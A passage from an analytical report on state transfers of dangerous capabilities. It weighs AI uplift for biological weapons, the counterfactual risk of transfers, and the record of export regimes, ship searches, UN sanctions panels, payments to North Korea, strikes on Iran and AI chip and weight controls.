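
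Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks, though the AI group got further through almost every stage. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

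Many people took this as proof that tacit knowledge was the real barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges that conclusion using the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one of the tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on stage. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

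This makes the trial weaker evidence about current models, though it does not show what a repeat trial would find. Some participants who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab work anyway.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials from 2023 onwards, with results ranging from no significant benefit to this fourfold improvement. The trials used different tasks and models, so it is hard to infer a trend from their results.

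Company tests of newer models suggest that the danger is growing. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It said that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but was not certain. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* highlights how much that judgement depends on labour-intensive tests. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November.

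However, Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and an experiment confirmed that it worked. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models tested by the UK institute had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a full genetic design.

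Novices are also the wrong people to study if the concern is one government helping another, because a client state would assign trained scientists to the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that states gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start with more, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when they combine it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. The same research can serve medicine or weapons, so these cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

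On this evidence, AI does not yet let an untrained person make a biological weapon reliably, but it may already shorten the work of a capable team. An autocracy that gave a client an unrestricted model would increase the danger most if the client already had a weapons programme.

### If the recipient would have got it anyway

A transfer adds to the danger only for the time the recipient would otherwise have lacked the capability. Suppose that three states have a capability and a supplier passes it to seven more. If those seven would never have got it otherwise, the transfer raises the 50-year risk of catastrophe from 14 to 39 per cent. If they would have developed, bought or downloaded it two years later, the transfer adds only 14 holder-years, two for each of the seven, to the 486 that would have accumulated anyway.

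| When the seven would have got it anyway | 50-year risk without the transfer | 50-year risk with it | Added by the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.9% | 39.4% | 25.4 points |
| After 20 years | 30.2% | 39.4% | 9.1 points |
| After two years | 38.5% | 39.4% | 0.9 points |
| After one year | 38.9% | 39.4% | 0.4 points |

If only one disaster in a hundred were existential, a transfer that came two years early would add about 0.014 percentage points to existential risk, or about one chance in 7,000.

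For AI the delay may be even shorter. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A supplier that gave an ally a leading closed model would save the ally a few months' wait for an open-weight model of similar hacking ability. Many specialised biology tools are public too. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 specialised biology tools in 76 countries. Of the tools it examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source.

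Withholding the rest may not work for long. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, a developer that publishes a description of a tool but withholds the tool itself only delays its spread.

AI developers use the same reasoning to justify releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the company Reflection, compares the company's model with Kimi K3, which was already available, to see whether releasing the new model would add to the risk of biological weapons. Neither model gave novices material help in a trial without laboratory work, but the trial was too small to be statistically significant, so this is weak reassurance. A deeper problem is that if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each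 can truthfully say that it added very little danger while the total keeps growing. Governments that supply weapons could excuse their transfers in the same way.

Bringing a danger forward can also add more risk than the table shows, because the first years may be the most dangerous. Software companies need time to fix flaws that a new model can find, and governments need time to prepare vaccines and screening. If p is 1 per cent a year for the first two years and 0.1 per cent afterwards, when defences have caught up, a transfer two years early would add 7.6 percentage points to the 50-year risk of a disaster, about nine times the earlier figure.

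Recipients can get some capabilities only through a transfer. Weapons-grade uranium, collections of dangerous pathogens and the experience gained in a state weapons laboratory are not publicly available, and a government can keep its best AI model secret for years. Published information alone would not have given Syria the reactor that North Korea helped it build.

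## What has stopped or slowed transfers

Even a measure that only delays a transfer can reduce the danger. Governments have tried agreements among suppliers, ship searches, sanctions, payments, pressure on clients and bombing. They are now adapting some of these measures to AI.

### Agreements among suppliers

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the voluntary agreement that long limited American drone exports, has 35 members, which agree to common export rules and enforce them through their own laws. If a missile or drone exceeds the agreement's limits on payload and range, members start with a presumption against selling it, and they do not export factories for making it. The payload limit comes from the weight of a simple nuclear weapon, about 500 kilograms, and the range limit of 300 kilometres from the distance that mattered in the smallest regions where the negotiators thought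 a nuclear war likely (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*).

Spector lists several successes for diplomacy based on these standards. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up their joint Condor II missile in 1990, and Brazil and South Africa later ended their own programmes. He grants that nearly all of these cases also had other causes, such as a new government or a wish for better relations with the West. A sceptical article from the Arms Control Association calls the MTCR's achievements "minimal at best" and says that even in the strongest cases the embargo was only a contributing factor. On both accounts, the agreement helped governments that already had reasons to stop.

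The Missile Technology Control Regime did much less to stop governments that wanted to continue their missile programs. Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built up their missile forces outside the agreement, as did India before it joined in 2016. China promised in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to halt missile exports, but Chinese firms kept sending missile technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. American officials have usually blamed weak enforcement in a vast economy rather than deliberate policy. That explanation would be less plausible for a government that used AI to monitor every shipment.

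The limits also fit drones badly. The Shahed-136 has a long range but carries far less than 500 kilograms. Russia's membership in the MTCR did not block its purchase of a drone factory from Iran, because the rules restrict sellers and Iran is not a member. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* says the agreement has worked less well against drones and cruise missiles than against ballistic missiles. Since 2017 the United States has proposed looser rules for some drones. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), supporters argue that foreign competitors are taking business from American manufacturers.

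The Nuclear Suppliers Group has similar weaknesses. Exporters first met in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device with material from a reactor it had received for peaceful use. According to South Asian Voices, the group now has 48 members, decides by consensus and leaves enforcement to each member. Khan's network exploited this by buying through firms in member countries. Carnegie Endowment (2011) reports that the group lifted its restrictions on India in 2008 at the request of the United States, and that by 2011 China was planning to sell more reactors to Pakistan. Consensus makes new rules hard to adopt, but Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests that it may also stop rival powers from undoing the old ones.

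### Searching ships

The United States had to let the *So San* go in 2002 because no treaty banned missile sales (Carnegie Endowment, 2002). The United States also sold missiles itself. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, partly in response to the embarrassment of releasing the ship.

The initiative did not change the law. Nikitin (2018), in *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, describes its method as the "broken tail-light scenario", in which officials look for any available legal reason to stop a suspect cargo, much as police might pull over a suspect's car for a minor fault. By 2018, 105 countries had endorsed its principles. Eleven had also signed agreements that let American personnel board ships flying their flags, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest shipping registries. American personnel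 can typically board if the country does not object within two hours, but permission to board does not always include permission to seize the cargo.

American officials claimed 11 interceptions over nine months in 2004 and 2005, and more than 30 by July 2006. They published few details, and Nikitin says it is unclear how many of the interceptions would have happened anyway. Pollack's figures show no change in deliveries of complete missiles after 2003, which is a reason for doubt. The *BBC China* seizure is the best-known success, but it was probably a separate operation.

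The larger gap is that the initiative covers only commercial transport. It could not have stopped the Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missile cargo in North Korea in 2002. It also would not have helped against Iran's drone shipments to Russia across the Caspian Sea, which only five countries border. Searches work against smugglers who have to use other countries' ports, but much less well against transfers between cooperating governments.

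### The Security Council and its experts

UN sanctions apply more widely because they bind every member state. Resolution 1540 requires all countries to control materials for weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. Some, such as Cyprus and Iraq, have adopted the MTCR's list to comply. The Security Council's measures against North Korea go further and ban all its arms exports. But the Council depends on governments to enforce its rules, and any of its five permanent members can block a decision.

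From 2009, a panel of eight experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and named the culprits in public reports. The UN Security Council renewed the panel's mandate every year without a dissenting vote until 2024. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*).

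Russia's representative said that the panel published biased information and that the sanctions on North Korea were no longer relevant. Russia had wanted all the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have allowed any permanent member to end them by vetoing the renewal. The United States replied that the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

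The American explanation is more convincing because Russia was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine. China argued more generally that the sanctions had failed to make North Korea disarm and had hurt ordinary North Koreans. That argument may justify changing the sanctions, but it doesn't explain why the recording of violations should stop.

The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea closed on 30 April 2024, although the sanctions remain legally binding. According to *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024), the panel's final report found that North Korea was making more of its own missile parts but probably still had to import some materials for solid fuel. Import controls could therefore still have limited its missile production when the panel closed.

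On 16 October 2024, eleven countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The UK government's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024) lists them as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The team is not part of the UN, so Russia cannot veto its work, but it also lacks the UN's authority. Russia and China can dismiss it more easily because it has no member from outside the American-led alliances. The team tries to make up for this by giving governments a chance to respond. It sent advance notice to 35 countries before publishing its 2026 report on North Korean labourers.

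That report also shows that exposure alone achieves little. The UN had told all countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019, yet the team estimates that workers abroad earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Even the lower figure probably exceeds what missile sales earned in a typical boom year. North Korea has kept selling weapons to Russia despite this income, which should in principle reduce its need to sell them.

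### Paying North Korea to stop

A government that sells missiles for money could be paid to stop, and North Korea invited such offers for years. In 1992 it contacted Israel through a Korean-American jeweller, hoping for investment in a flooded gold mine. According to Space Daily, the former Israeli diplomat Eytan Bentsur told a Japanese newspaper that Israel was willing to put $30 million into the mine and perhaps another $1 billion into a wider deal. In return, North Korea would have stopped exporting missiles to Iran and other countries.

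Accounts differ on why the talks failed. The Arms Control Association's *Negotiating an End to North Korea's Missile-Making* blames the United States, which wanted to keep up pressure on North Korea over its nuclear programme and insisted that Israel end the talks. Bentsur's account adds that Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, doubted that North Korea was serious. The Israelis were also poorly coordinated. The Times of Israel reports that a delegation from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was in Pyongyang at the same time as the diplomats, without their knowledge. Iran was acquiring Nodong missile technology at the time, so a lasting agreement would have prevented more in 1993 than at any later date.

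The United States opened its own talks with North Korea in 1996 and turned down a request for compensation in the first round, according to the Arms Control Association. In 1999 a North Korean ambassador asked Israel for $1 billion in cash. Israel offered food aid instead and nothing came of it, according to a defector's account in Israel Hayom's *North Korea tried to extort $1B from Israel* (2018). In July 2000 North Korea asked the United States for $1 billion a year, and the talks ended in stalemate, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate* reported. The American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, objected to paying North Korea cash for "stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The annual sum was also more than three times what the missile trade had plausibly earned in its best years.

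Within months the two sides nearly reached a deal anyway. Wit, Hood and colleagues (2011), in *Missile Negotiations with North Korea*, set out its main terms. North Korea would stop developing, producing, testing and deploying medium- and long-range missiles, and would stop exporting them. Other countries would launch perhaps three satellites a year for it, and the United States would provide food or energy worth perhaps several hundred million dollars. This avoided cash payments, but three disputes remained:

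- North Korea would accept a ban on missiles with a range of 500 kilometres or more, while the United States wanted the MTCR's limit of 300, which would have covered Scuds.
- North Korea would not destroy missiles it had already deployed.
- It opposed inspections on the ground and thought satellites were enough, though it hinted that it might allow visits to factories that were converting to civilian work.

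President Bill Clinton's term ended before the two sides could settle these points, and the Bush administration did not pursue the deal. North Korea seems to have been willing to give up its missile exports in return for something else, which supports the view that it sold missiles for money. But by 2000 most of the complete missiles had already reached their buyers. North Korea was also secretly helping Syria with a nuclear reactor, which a missile agreement would not have covered. Paying a government to stop selling dangerous weapons also rewards it for having them to sell, which might encourage other governments to seek the same reward.

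### Pressure from a patron

A government that protects another has more to withhold than an outside negotiator does. The United States persuaded Argentina in 1985 not to supply Libya with reprocessing facilities, and also persuaded Israel not to upgrade China's Harpy drones. Spector's list includes two more cases in which American protection probably mattered. In 1990, Taiwan gave up a satellite launcher that could have been turned into a missile. In 2001, South Korea agreed with the United States to keep the range of its missiles below 300 kilometres, a limit the two countries later relaxed. Both clients gave up or limited their own weapons rather than cancelling a sale, so these cases are only indirect evidence about transfers.

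This kind of pressure works only if the patron wants restraint. Russia now supplies North Korea with oil and air defences and could make further help conditional on an end to missile exports, but it is the main buyer of those missiles. An AI superpower would have no patron. A poor autocracy that imported its chips and surveillance software might depend on another autocracy that didn't object to its client's sales.

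### Bombing the factories

Between 2024 and April 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's arms industry on a scale no other supplier in this history has faced. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) counts more than 40 sites linked to ballistic missiles, almost 20 to cruise missiles and more than 20 to drones. The attackers concentrated on bottlenecks such as guidance, propulsion and final assembly, but also hit universities, steel plants and carbon fibre plants.

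The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) claimed that the campaign had destroyed more than 85 per cent of Iran's defence industry. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, later put the figure at 90 per cent and said that Iran would be unable to rebuild its weapons for years, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CENTCOM commander says Operation Epic Fury severely degraded Iran’s military*.

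By November 2026, however, Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half its pre-war rate, a Western official told Bloomberg. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) cites a low-confidence American intelligence estimate that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left. Its ability to attack with drones may recover faster. An American official said Iran could fully restore it in as little as six months, The Jerusalem Post reported.

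These figures conflict less than they seem to, because assembling a missile is much easier than making its parts. Lamson thinks that Iran could build hundreds or thousands of missiles and drones from components it finished before the war, but that replacing the industry that made them will be far harder. If so, the monthly output overstates the recovery and should fall as the stock of components runs down, unless Iran can import what it needs. Croucher describes how agents put front companies in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates between the manufacturer and the missile plant, so an Iranian buyer rarely appears on the paperwork. CSIS expects Pakistan and the Caspian to take over if the Emirates stopped serving as a hub. Russia has also reportedly sent Iran finished weapons (South China Morning Post, *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles*,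 2026; Ben Ari, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*, 2026), though the White House disputes the findings that Ben Ari describes.

The effect on Iran's supplies to others is harder to see. The strikes may have reduced exports for a time, since a government short of missiles has good reason to keep those it makes. They did not disarm the Houthis, who resumed their attacks on Saudi Arabia three months after the bombing of Iranian factories stopped. They also could not affect the drone plant at Alabuga, which no longer depends on Iran because Russia already has the knowledge to make the drones.

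Israel's 2007 attack on Syria's reactor achieved more with far less force. The reactor was a single large building that Syria could not hide again or replace without years of foreign help. Most missile and drone industries are more scattered, and bombing a site does not destroy copies of files kept elsewhere. Force is also hardest to use against the most important suppliers, because attacking a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that limiting transfers is meant to prevent.

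### Chips, model weights and images

Export controls on chips are the AI controls most like the older ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Very few companies can produce either. But chips are small and valuable, so they attract smugglers, and outsiders can't measure the smuggling well. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

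Chip controls also slow the training of new models more than the transfer of finished ones, because an ally can run a copied model on a single good server. The controls can still limit how many copies the ally runs, which may matter more as armies and hackers come to rely on large numbers of AI agents.

Governments have barely begun to control AI model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, except open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. That leaves protection mostly to the developers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, lists 38 ways to steal a model and concludes that protecting one from the most capable states would take much more investment. Better security would help against thieves and disloyal employees, but it wouldn't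 stop a government from giving its own model away.

Limits on satellite images work only if everyone with good satellites follows them. If MizarVision got its images from Western satellites, as EurAsian Times says, the American limits on pictures of the war with Iran could have left it with fewer images to analyse. But these limits will matter less as China's own satellites improve.

The United States has also put sanctions on the companies involved, which freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. Foreign banks that handle significant transactions for these companies may lose their accounts with American banks, as U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs* explains. This can ruin a company that trades in dollars. MizarVision reportedly replied with a job advertisement that included a screenshot of the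 sanctions notice, and said it was the type to "accept with a grin and keep charging forward".

American sanctions may do some harm to a company whose customers and banks are mostly in China, but it has little to lose from being cut off from American ones. Arms brokers are more exposed because they have to move money across borders. On 10 June 2026 the United States sanctioned 13 more people and companies for trying to obtain weapons for Iran, including shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran's Weapons Procurement* (2026). Some of them worked for Mustad, a Hong Kong firm that had been sanctioned the month before. Each round raises the brokers' costs, but the need for another so soon suggests that the network had more people and companies to draw on.

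An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, might achieve more than any of these measures. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Either government could use the channel to warn the other that someone had stolen a dangerous model, or to ask about an attack that seemed to come from the other's client. They might eventually agree not to give certain models to armed groups.

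During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because each had more to lose than to gain from new nuclear states. China and the United States would have a similar reason to keep AI that can design pathogens away from almost everyone else. But China's missile pledges show that promises can have little effect without enforcement, and a copied model would be harder to detect than a shipment of missile parts.

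### What the brakes depend on

These measures rely on four different things, and a regime's security at home affects them differently.

| The brake depends on | Examples | Against a regime that is secure at home |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's need for trade or aid | Sanctions, payments, pressure from a patron | Weaker if it works through public discontent; still strong if the regime itself needs the goods |
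| Its fear of force | Strikes, threats of retaliation | Still works, unless the regime has nuclear weapons or can rebuild quickly |
| Its own interest in restraint | Supplier agreements, talks between rivals | Still works, for as long as the regime sees the same interest |
| A physical bottleneck | Ship searches, chip controls, attacks on key plants | Still works for hardware, but not for files or knowledge |

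Ordinary trade sanctions lose the most force as a regime becomes entrenched, because a regime that does not fear its public can wait them out. But a chip embargo threatens the regime's means of control, so it could be the one kind of trade pressure that grows stronger with entrenchment, though only until the regime can make its own chips or find another seller.

A poor entrenched regime could therefore still be pressured. It would need foreign parts, its cargo would often pass through other countries' ports, and it might accept payment to stop selling, as North Korea nearly did. A superpower with nuclear weapons and its own chip industry could ignore most of this pressure. Other countries could guard their own technology and make smuggling harder for the superpower's clients, but the superpower would decide what to supply based mainly on its own view of the risks.
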